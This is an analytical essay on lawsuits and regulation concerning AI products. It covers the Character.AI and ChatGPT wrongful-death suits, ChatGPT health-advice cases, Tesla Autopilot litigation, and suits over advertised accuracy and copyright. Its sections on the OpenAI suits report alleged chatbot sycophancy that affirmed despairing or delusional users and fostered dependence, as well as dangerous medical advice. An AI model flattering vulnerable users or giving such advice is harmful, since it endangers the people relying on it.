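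Design and expression are harder to separate in Garcia's case. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". This is plausible for age checks, which might have kept a 14-year-old off the app. But a chatbot stutters by producing words, so designing it to stutter is partly expression. If a tendency to sound human counts as design, a tendency to agree with users or invent facts could count too. Later plaintiffs who want to sue over accuracy need courts to accept that extension.

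On free speech, Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but it still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. The company mostly compared the chatbot to video games and social media, and Conway wanted to know how they were alike. The US Supreme Court protects games because they communicate ideas, and a website's choice of posts because the company expresses something by choosing. Conway cited Justice Barrett, who had asked in a 2024 case whether a person makes any expressive choice when a company leaves the decision to a language model. Conway was "not prepared" to call the output speech at that stage. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from a free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory. The criticism has some merit, because a reader can learn an idea from a text that nobody chose to write.

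Conway also found that the company may have had a duty of care. A duty to prevent a suicide usually depends on custody, which the company never had over Sewell, but by releasing the app it had created a foreseeable risk that it was in a position to control. She allowed the claim for failure to warn because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

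Conway's treatment of Google may discourage safety research. The founders of Character Technologies had built a chatbot called LaMDA while working at Google. Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety policies, and Google employees had also studied the dangers of such models. Google later supplied computing power to Character Technologies and licensed its model. Conway ruled that Google's internal reports, if Garcia described them correctly, could show that Google knew the app was defective. Google's earlier caution thus became evidence against it, much as Chrysler's cost calculation did in the door-latch case.

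Conway refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and several similar ones. The parties to one of these, a Colorado case, were still completing their agreement in April, according to *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026). The terms are secret. Mondaq notes that the Garcia settlement came before the court ruled on the merits, so no court decided whether the output was protected speech, whether the design was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. No appeals court reviewed Conway's distinction between design and ideas.

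### The California cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and their law firm, Edelson (2026), describes the suit as the first wrongful death case against the company. Their claims include strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn, according to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*. In November 2025, the two organizations behind Garcia's suit filed seven more cases on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old. Four of the seven had died by suicide.

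The plaintiffs allege several defects, mostly in GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT from May 2024:

- **Sycophancy.** OpenAI trained the model in a way that made it flatter and agree with users, so it confirmed the beliefs of people who were despairing or delusional. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes the claim that the upgrade to GPT-4o caused the mental illness and suicide of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin.
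- **Human manner and memory.** A memorandum attached to the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) says that ChatGPT stored intimate details, imitated empathy and kept conversations going, which made users dependent on it.
- **Weak safeguards.** The Raines say OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, yet the system never ended the conversations.
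- **Hurried testing.** According to the Raines, OpenAI squeezed months of safety tests into a week so that it could launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event. The seven later suits allege that it ignored internal warnings about sycophancy, Fortune (2025) reported.

OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, it said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, and that he had violated its terms of use by bypassing the safeguards. If both the referral count and the 377 flags are accurate, the software detected the danger, and the dispute is about what it should have done next.

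OpenAI's other defenses vary with the case. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the company's filings call ChatGPT a "software-based service". In a federal suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make about a shooting in Canada, because the complaints over that attack allege that OpenAI's leaders overruled a recommendation to notify the police about the future attacker's account.

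On February 3, 2026, a San Francisco judge combined 12 of the California cases into one proceeding, JCCP No. 5431, and paused them until a new judge took over. OpenAI supported the plan. The Raines and First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by her son after he had used ChatGPT, opposed it. Coordination keeps the parties from having to argue the same points in each case, but it also made the Raines, who had sued first, wait for the others.

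In July the new judge, Ethan Schulman, was still planning the litigation. Lawyers expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, and the proceeding could last for years, according to Swift (2026), *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Schulman approved the plaintiffs' leadership team in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December 1 there were 33 suits, and the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still central, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

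The Daily Journal reports that federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt a wrongful death suit that overlaps with one of the state cases. He pointed out that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and OpenAI may have known more about self-harm than about violence toward others.

Whether a chatbot is legally a product may matter less than the attention to that question suggests. In the Los Angeles social media litigation, a judge dismissed the product liability claims in 2023 but kept the negligence claims, and a jury still held companies liable in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) mentions two such verdicts that month, including this one. If Schulman rules that ChatGPT is a service, the families can probably still argue that OpenAI was careless in testing its model.

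The clearest court-ordered change so far is like an output patch, but it covers one user instead of one name. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A judge ordered the company to keep his account blocked and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it had already suspended the account the day before she sued.

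### Proving a safer design and a cause

The Raines rely partly on the consumer-expectations test, arguing that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). That test would not require them to name a better design. California's risk-utility test is also unusually favorable to plaintiffs. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff there has only had to show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In practice, though, a jury will want to know what OpenAI should have done instead.

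National Law Review suggests that language models may not fit this analysis, because no particular line of code produces a particular answer. It quotes Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, who has written that developers do not know precisely why their models produce one word rather than another. This obstacle seems to me weaker than it sounds.

 

An expert could run the same conversations many times through the original system and a modified one, then count how often each gives a dangerous reply. Researchers use drug trials in much the same way to establish that a treatment works, without explaining every patient's outcome.

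The jury must also weigh the drawbacks of a safer design. One proposal is that ChatGPT should end a conversation when it detects suicidal intent. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.2 million of its 800 million users. A detector that caught all of them but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would cut off about 8 million other people every week, including novelists and worried parents. Ending the conversation could also harm someone who is in real danger and has nobody else to talk to. Referring the user to a person or switching to a more careful model would probably be easier to defend as the better design.

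Causation is harder to prove. According to the World Health Organization, about 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect on anyone, though this figure is rough because its users are not a random sample of the world's population. Using ChatGPT before dying is therefore almost no evidence that it contributed to the death. Each family has to show that the design was a substantial factor in that particular death, and OpenAI can point to earlier illness, other influences and the user's own decision.

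Chat logs help the plaintiffs in these suits. The families can often show what the user wrote, how the chatbot replied and how the user's plans developed, whereas a family suing over a film can only guess how the viewer interpreted it. The logs cannot show what would have happened if the chatbot had given a better reply.

### Wrong health advice

Two suits from 2026 concern the accuracy of ChatGPT's advice more directly. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In the other, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. They claim that ChatGPT was in effect practicing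 medicine without a license (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

An age check or a crisis hotline would not have addressed either complaint. The obvious fix is to give better medical advice or refuse to give any.

Causation may also be easier to prove than in the suicide cases. Stopping such drugs abruptly can cause seizures, and a neurologist can say whether the schedule was too fast by the standards of accepted practice. For the embolism, doctors can estimate how much earlier treatment would have helped. The plaintiffs must still prove that they relied on the advice and that the patient's condition would not have led to the same result without it.

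They face a legal difficulty because they are suing over content, which Conway's ruling excludes from product liability. The closest precedent, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), is also discouraging. Two people needed liver transplants after they used an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms and ate them. A federal appeals court held that the book's information was not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check it. But the court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other judges had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might also be a product. A medication schedule written for one patient looks more like a chart, or a doctor's instructions, than like an encyclopedia. OpenAI's own model also wrote the schedule, whereas the publisher in *Winter* had not written the book.

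The plaintiffs could find evidence of a safer design in OpenAI's own tests. In May 2025 the company published HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. GPT-4o scored 32%, and o3, a slower model that reasons before it answers, scored 60%. If a weaker model gave a patient bad advice while OpenAI had a much better one available, a lawyer could ask what using the better one for medical questions would have cost. The scores make that question reasonable, though they don't show that o3 would have handled these two patients correctly.

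OpenAI had already prepared a contractual defense. In October 2025 its usage policies barred people from using its services for tailored medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. The company said that ChatGPT's behavior had not changed, so the rule served as a disclaimer. Three months later it launched ChatGPT Health, which can connect to medical records and carries a notice that it is not for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI was evidently not withdrawing from health questions, so courts may have to decide how much such a notice protects the company when its product encourages users to ask the kinds of questions the notice excludes.

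### What the companies changed

The companies' own announcements make it possible to date their main safety changes:

| Date | Company and change | Type | Recent events |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI adds a crisis-line pop-up, stricter content rules for minors and reminders that characters are not real | Design change and disclaimer | Garcia sues |
| December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a more cautious model for teenagers | Design change | Families in Texas sue |
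| March 2025 | Character.AI offers parents a weekly activity email | None of the four; answers unchanged | Suits pending |
| April 2025 | OpenAI removes a GPT-4o update that had made it more sycophantic | Withdrawal | Users complain |
| August 2025 | OpenAI makes GPT-5 the default in place of GPT-4o | Design change | The Raines sue 19 days later |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | Design change for linked accounts | Raine suit, federal inquiry, Senate hearing |
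| October 2025 | OpenAI retrains GPT-5 to respond better to distress | Design change | Same pressures |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for users under 18 | Withdrawal | Suits, federal inquiry, new California law |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages and restricting content for likely minors | Design change | Seven more suits |
| February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Withdrawal | Suits name GPT-4o |
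| May 2026 | OpenAI lets adults nominate a trusted contact | None of the four; answers unchanged | Suits pending |

Unlike the defamation defendants, both companies made changes that protect people who never complained, but some of these protections depend on users. Parental controls work only if a family links its accounts. Users must also sign up for the trusted-contact feature, which Rinkerman describes. Under it, OpenAI may alert a friend or relative if its software and human reviewers find a serious risk of self-harm.

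OpenAI published measurements for its October 2025 update. Clinicians reviewed answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found 52% fewer inadequate answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In an automated test on more than 1,000 such conversations, 91% of the updated model's answers met OpenAI's standard, up from 77% for the August version of GPT-5. These results are better evidence of a design change than anything Google or Meta offered in the defamation cases. But OpenAI chose the conversations and wrote the standard, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The tests also did not measure whether fewer people came to harm.

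A later case suggests that the changes were incomplete. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced parental controls, retrained GPT-5 and retired GPT-4o. His father's suit alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical discussions and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he expressed suicidal thoughts. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the father counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia" or "flourishing" in three sessions. The family had not been worried about ChatGPT, and parents who see no danger are unlikely to turn on optional controls. However, one disputed case is little evidence of the overall rate of dangerous replies.

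### Lawsuits, legislators and the press

Private litigation probably caused Character.AI's first changes, or at least affected their timing. The company announced them on the day Garcia sued, and it introduced its model for teenagers within days of the Texas suit. It had presumably begun work on these changes earlier, perhaps because it expected to be sued.

OpenAI made its earliest improvements before the Raines sued, so the lawsuits cannot explain them. It reversed the sycophantic update in April 2025 and released GPT-5 in August, reporting at launch that the model had cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6% in its tests. The lawsuits are more likely to have prompted OpenAI's parental controls. On the day the Raines sued, the company said it was planning these controls, and it released them about a month later.

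By then, other pressures had become hard to separate from the suits. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into seven companies' chatbots in September 2025, and senators held a hearing the same month. California then passed a law on companion chatbots, and two senators proposed banning them for minors. When Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors, it cited news reports and questions from regulators, not lawsuits. A defendant has an obvious reason to leave lawsuits out of such an explanation. But Meta, a competitor that was not a defendant in these death suits, also suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026, which suggests a cause that affected the whole industry.

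But the lawsuits helped create that wider pressure. Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified at the Senate hearing, and Garcia (2025) attached her complaint and Character Technologies' motion to dismiss as exhibits. Such pressures reinforce each other, as Goldberg and Zipursky argued about cars, and the families' cases gave legislators and journalists much of their material.

Customers sometimes pushed in the opposite direction from the lawsuits. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested that they missed its warmth, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired the model six months later, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Low demand may be the whole explanation, but keeping a model that so many plaintiffs called defective also carried a growing legal risk. On sycophancy, at least, liability could put pressure on companies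 that the market did not.

Meta's settlement over teenagers' use of social media shows how much more public enforcers can demand than private plaintiffs. A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties in March 2026, and in August a court there ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harms to young people. *Jury selection begins in Meta youth harms trial in California federal court* (Ortutay, 2026) described a further case by 29 states, which wanted heavy penalties and changes to Meta's platforms. Meta settled later that month. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) suggests that the settlement encouraged state attorneys general to bring similar claims against OpenAI in October. Meta has also faced private suits, and Law360's *Jury Selection Starts In 2nd Social Media Bellwether In LA* reports that Meta and Snap returned to court for a second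 trial over children's mental health.

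## Consumer suits over advertised abilities

The families suing OpenAI have to prove that a chatbot contributed to a death. A customer who sues over an advertisement has the simpler task of showing that the product falls short of what the seller said about it. Consumer-protection law covers that gap, which a company can close by improving the product or by promising less.

Suppose a company advertises a transcription tool as 99% accurate when it gets 90% of words right. Reaching 99% would cost $5 million a year. Advertising the true figure would cost almost nothing except the profit from customers who leave. If that lost profit is $3 million a year, changing the advertisement is cheaper, but if it is $8 million, fixing the tool is cheaper. The law's effect on accuracy therefore depends on how much customers care about accuracy and whether a rival's tool is more accurate.

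Promising less can still help customers if the new claim is specific. A customer who reads that a tool is 90% accurate can look for one that is 95% accurate, whereas a notice that AI can make mistakes does not help them choose. But the tool makes as many errors as before, and a more honest advertisement does little for strangers, such as a pedestrian in front of an automated car.

Tesla is the best test of how companies choose, because private plaintiffs, a state regulator and the federal car-safety agency all pursued it over the same technology.

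### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, but the driver is supposed to stay alert. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was using it in a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

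Neither victim had bought anything from Tesla, so this was a product liability case, not a consumer-protection one. Tesla's advertising still mattered, because the plaintiffs argued that the name "Autopilot" and chief executive Elon Musk's claims had encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. They also faulted its design for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads that Tesla's manual said it was not meant for, and for doing too little to keep them watching the road. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator.

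In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% at fault and McGee responsible for the rest. It set compensation at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer.

The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to cancel the award or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. A limit of three times Tesla's own share of the compensation would be about $130 million, which would cut its total bill from $243 million to a little over $170 million. A limit of three times the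 full compensation would be $387 million, which would not reduce the award.

Tesla has settled several similar cases since the verdict. One concerned Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died in 2023 when his Model S hit a fire truck at about 70 miles per hour with Autopilot on. Tesla settled before trial in September 2026, on confidential terms. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) attributes the settlement to a May 2025 ruling that let the family pursue a fraud claim over the name "Autopilot" and Musk's statements. That explanation is doubtful, because the ruling was 16 months old by then and the Miami verdict had since given Tesla a much clearer idea of what a jury might do.

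### The class action over self-driving

Thomas LoSavio paid Tesla $8,000 in early 2017 for two software packages, $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot and $3,000 for Full Self-Driving (FSD). He says he relied on the promise that every new Tesla already had the hardware it needed to drive itself, and on Musk's prediction that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would cross the United States without anyone touching the controls.

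In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed LoSavio to sue on behalf of thousands of other Californian buyers. Her ruling, *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), explains that under California's consumer statutes the plaintiff must show a false statement that a reasonable person would consider important when deciding whether to buy. Customers can recover the difference between what they paid and the value of what they received. LoSavio's lawyers say that the self-driving software was worth nothing, so buyers should get all their money back.

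Tesla relied partly on disclaimers. Its website said that self-driving features depended on software validation and regulatory approval, and its manuals told drivers to stay in control. Lin did not think these notices canceled the hardware promise, because a buyer could believe that the car was ready and only awaiting regulatory approval. LoSavio had evidence that Tesla had never applied for the approval it needed in California. If so, the notice about approval may have misled buyers further by giving an innocent explanation for the delay. Musk later told investors that Tesla would have to replace the computers in many older cars whose owners had paid for FSD, and that this would be "painful and difficult".

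LoSavio also asked the court to bar Tesla from making the hardware claim until its cars could drive themselves. Tesla could comply with such an order by improving the cars or by no longer making the claim. It had already removed the claim from its website in August 2024, but Lin let the request proceed because Tesla had not shown that it would never make the claim again.

In October 2026 a federal appeals court overturned Lin's decision to let the buyers sue together. The judges said the plaintiffs could not show that everyone in the group had seen the hardware claim, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Tesla's figures for December 2019 showed more than 11 million visitors to its website but only about 14,000 to the Autopilot page. Lin had found these figures unpersuasive because most visitors were not shopping for FSD.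 The appeals court did not decide whether Tesla had misled anyone, and the drivers have asked the full court to reconsider, as Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports.

If the ruling stands, it will remove most of the financial pressure on Tesla, because few people would pay a lawyer to pursue an $8,000 claim alone. Many buyers were already outside the group because Lin had included only those who bought before Tesla's arbitration agreement took effect in May 2017 or who had opted out of it.

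The case also suggests that where a company makes its promises affects how easily customers can sue. Even Lin had excluded the cross-country prediction, because Musk had made it only at a press conference and in three tweets, one of which drew about 2,300 responses. Everyone who buys a box of cereal sees the box, but AI companies often describe their products in interviews, demonstrations and social media posts, and it is hard to prove that a particular customer saw any of them.

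### What Tesla changed

Tesla made both kinds of change, but in response to different people:

| Date | Change | Type | Main outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Starts using the camera inside the car to check that drivers are attentive | Design change | Safety groups and the press |
| February 2022 | Disables a setting that let cars roll slowly through stop signs | Withdrawal | Federal recall |
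| February 2023 | Updates FSD in about 363,000 cars to handle junctions and speed limits better | Design change | Federal recall |
| December 2023 | Adds alerts and stricter attention checks to Autopilot in about 2 million cars | Design change | Federal recall |
| Spring 2024 | Renames its software "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" | Promises less | California regulator, class action |
| August 2024 | Removes the hardware claim from its Autopilot page | Promises less | Class action, California regulator |
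| January 2026 | Stops including automatic steering as standard in new cars in the US and Canada | Withdrawal | California regulator |
| February 2026 | Stops using the name "Autopilot" in Californian marketing | Promises less | California regulator |
| October 2026 | Drops "self-driving" branding in Europe | Promises less | European regulators |

The federal agency prompted most of the design changes. It had been investigating Autopilot crashes for more than two years before the December 2023 recall, and the update went to almost every Tesla in the country, whether or not anyone had sued. The repair was incomplete, and four months later the agency opened a second investigation because updated cars were still crashing and drivers could switch off part of the fix. Lawsuits over deaths, including *Benavides*, were under way before the recall and may have added to the pressure.

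California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) challenged Tesla's product names. It could threaten Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in the state, which no private plaintiff can do. The DMV made an earlier version of its accusations in July 2022 and filed its formal case in November 2023. Tesla then dropped the term "Full Self-Driving Capability", according to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*. An administrative judge later ruled that the name "Autopilot" was misleading too. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the judge's view that Tesla's naming belonged to "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers.

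The judge proposed suspending both licenses for 30 days. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, the department instead gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name. Tesla stopped using it in California and kept its licenses. Tesla also had a commercial motive for removing automatic steering from the standard equipment, because drivers who wanted the feature now had to subscribe to FSD.

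Private litigation was probably the main reason Tesla removed the hardware claim. In May 2024 the court narrowed the class action to the hardware claim and the cross-country prediction. Tesla deleted the hardware claim from its site three months later, and Lin ended the class period on July 31, 2024, because of the deletion. Deleting the claim therefore limited the number of customers who might be owed a refund. But the DMV case was pending at the same time, and the private plaintiffs first sued about six weeks after the DMV's original accusations, which may have prompted their suit.

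The Miami verdict led to no obvious design change. In December 2025, four months after a jury punished Tesla over a driver who reached for his phone, Musk said the latest version of FSD would let drivers text in some traffic conditions. Customers dislike repeated alerts, and Tesla evidently gave that more weight than the verdict, or believed its software had improved enough to justify the change.

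### Apple's delayed Siri

In June 2024 Apple demonstrated a new version of its voice assistant, Siri, that would answer personal questions using information from a customer's messages and apps. Apple advertised the new Siri when the iPhone 16 went on sale that September. On March 7, 2025, the company announced that the new features would be late, and it pulled the advertisements.

Customers sued about two weeks later, saying Apple had promoted AI abilities that did not exist and would not exist for years (Miller, 2026, *Apple Siri settlement*). Apple agreed in May 2026 to pay $250 million. The settlement covers the iPhone 15 Pro, the 15 Pro Max and every iPhone 16 model bought between June 10, 2024, and March 29, 2025 (Sellers, 2026, *A settlement website has been launched for Apple's $250 million class action*). Buyers can claim $25 to $95 per device until December 21, 2026 (AppleInsider,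 2026, *Claim your $25 in Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features*).

The change in advertising came before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit did not cause it. The lawsuit also probably did not make Apple work much harder on Siri. Apple earned about $112 billion in profit in the 2025 financial year, or roughly $300 million a day, so the settlement cost it less than a day's profit. Competition from better assistants gave it a much stronger reason to finish the product. The day after the settlement became public, Tsai (2026), in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*, still described the features as ones that "never shipped" and doubted that $25 would console someone who had bought an $800 phone to get them.

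Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said in 2025 that the company had held the features back because they did not work reliably enough. The suit therefore penalized Apple for advertising too early, not for its good decision to withhold unreliable software. Apple might have avoided this particular claim by releasing the features on time despite their errors. Customers could still have complained that the features worked badly, but that would have been harder to prove than that they were missing.

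Other companies will likely learn to wait until a feature works before advertising it. That would make advertising more honest and might slow the release of poor products, since a company that can't announce a feature early has less of a deadline to meet. But that lesson gives companies no direct reason to reduce errors in products already on sale.

### Claimed accuracy rates

An advertised accuracy figure is easier to test than a name such as "Autopilot", so lawsuits over such figures should put more direct pressure on companies to reduce error rates. Public enforcers have brought the clearest cases so far.

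Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general investigated and alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty. It agreed to tell customers about the risks of its products, and either to explain how it calculates any such rate it advertises or to have an independent auditor check the rate. The settlement did not set a maximum error rate.

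A hospital would have struggled to bring the same case, because checking the company's number takes much more work than publishing it. When a test finds no errors in *n* summaries, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a claim of less than 1 in 100,000, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. Disproving the claim would take less work if the true rate were much higher, but a doctor would still have to compare many summaries with the original records.

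The FTC had an easier case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed it was 98% accurate. According to the FTC's 2025 complaint, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text, little better than guessing. The settlement barred Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence but, as with the accessiBe overlay, let it keep selling the same tool.

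Private plaintiffs must also show that the advertising claim injured them. In *MillerKing v. DoNotPay*, an Illinois law firm sued a company that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The firm argued that DoNotPay was misleading people about its qualifications and competing unfairly. A federal judge dismissed the case in November 2023 because the firm had not shown that it had lost clients or money, so no court examined how good the robot's legal work was.

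The FTC could act against DoNotPay without an injured competitor. It alleged that the company had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's, and in 2024 DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims unless it had evidence for them. Such an order can improve accuracy indirectly. A company can respond by dropping the claim, but if it wants to keep it, it has to measure its error rate, and it may decide to fix the tool if the rate is high.

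### What eight states want from OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated suits against OpenAI, each in its own courts. They allege that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children. Bernard and Hendrix describe a parallel claim that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". The examples of harm include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, so these suits concern ordinary accuracy as well as the self-harm and delusions at issue in the families' cases.

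OpenAI defeated Walters's defamation suit partly because it had warned users that ChatGPT could produce false information. That warning could cause it difficulty here, because the states can ask why it also calls the product reliable. OpenAI can answer that a reliable product may still make some mistakes, or that "trustworthy and reliable" is general praise that no reasonable customer takes as a factual promise. American courts often accept the second argument, so a company may face less legal risk if it advertises in vague terms than if it gives a specific figure.

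According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values. OpenAI responded by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. These measures address the claims about children but have little to do with whether ChatGPT's tax advice is correct.

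A state has several advantages over a private plaintiff:

- It can collect civil penalties for each violation, on top of any compensation for victims. Iowa's consumer-fraud law allows up to $40,000 per violation and Arizona's up to $10,000. If a court treated each of 10,000 misled Iowans as a separate violation, the maximum would be $400 million, though judges have discretion and often award far less.
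- It does not need permission to represent a class. The problem that stopped the Tesla buyers, proving that each of them had seen the same statement, is much less serious for a state, which can often win by showing that the statement was likely to mislead people.
- An arbitration clause in a customer's contract does not bind the state, because the state never signed it.
- It can usually demand documents and testimony before it sues, without waiting for discovery.
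- It can seek an order that protects the whole public. Lin limited the proposed order against Tesla to buyers who might want FSD again, since the others would gain nothing from it.

These powers make a design change more likely but don't guarantee one. If the states prove only that "trustworthy and reliable" was false, OpenAI can delete the phrase. To get better answers, the states would have to persuade a court to order changes to the product itself, and someone would then have to define an acceptable error rate and measure it. Most of the states' demands for child safety are easier to write into an order, because an outsider can see whether a company has age checks or parental controls.

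The amounts at stake are much larger than in the Apple case. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) puts Meta's settlement over children's safety at $18 billion, 72 times what Apple agreed to pay. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable and that the penalties could reach billions of dollars. Five weeks after suing, Uthmeier joined the brief asking the appeals court to cancel or reduce the *Benavides* award.

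## Publishers' copyright and trademark suits

The eight states suing OpenAI say that its answers are less reliable than the company claims. Publishers who sue AI companies usually complain instead that the companies copied their work without paying for it. Copyright protects an author's wording, so a chatbot that reproduces an article exactly creates more legal risk than one that garbles it. There is little reason to expect such suits to make AI more accurate, and some could make it less accurate.

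Publishers object when developers copy their works to train models, when chatbots reproduce protected text, and when chatbots attribute invented text to their publications. Only the last of these is hallucination, and publishers challenge it mainly under trademark law.

### Books for training

In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. It had also bought printed books in bulk, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a language model on books was fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) explains that he distinguished legally purchased books from pirated ones.

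Anthropic settled the piracy claims before trial. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the deal in July 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026), and several appeals followed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books. At $20 a copy, the same books would have cost less than $10 million, so other developers now have a strong reason to buy theirs. Anthropic had begun buying books before anyone sued. It hired a former head of Google's book-scanning partnerships in February 2024, six months before the complaint.

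The settlement does not make Claude more truthful, because a purchased book contains the same words as a pirated one. It requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but the company told the court that they were not in the training data of any commercially released model. If so, destroying them cannot change Claude's answers. One class member wanted Anthropic to name the sources of Claude's outputs, which might have helped users catch errors, but Judge Martínez-Olguín held that this was outside the settlement's scope. Authors can still sue over outputs, since they gave up only their claims about past copying.

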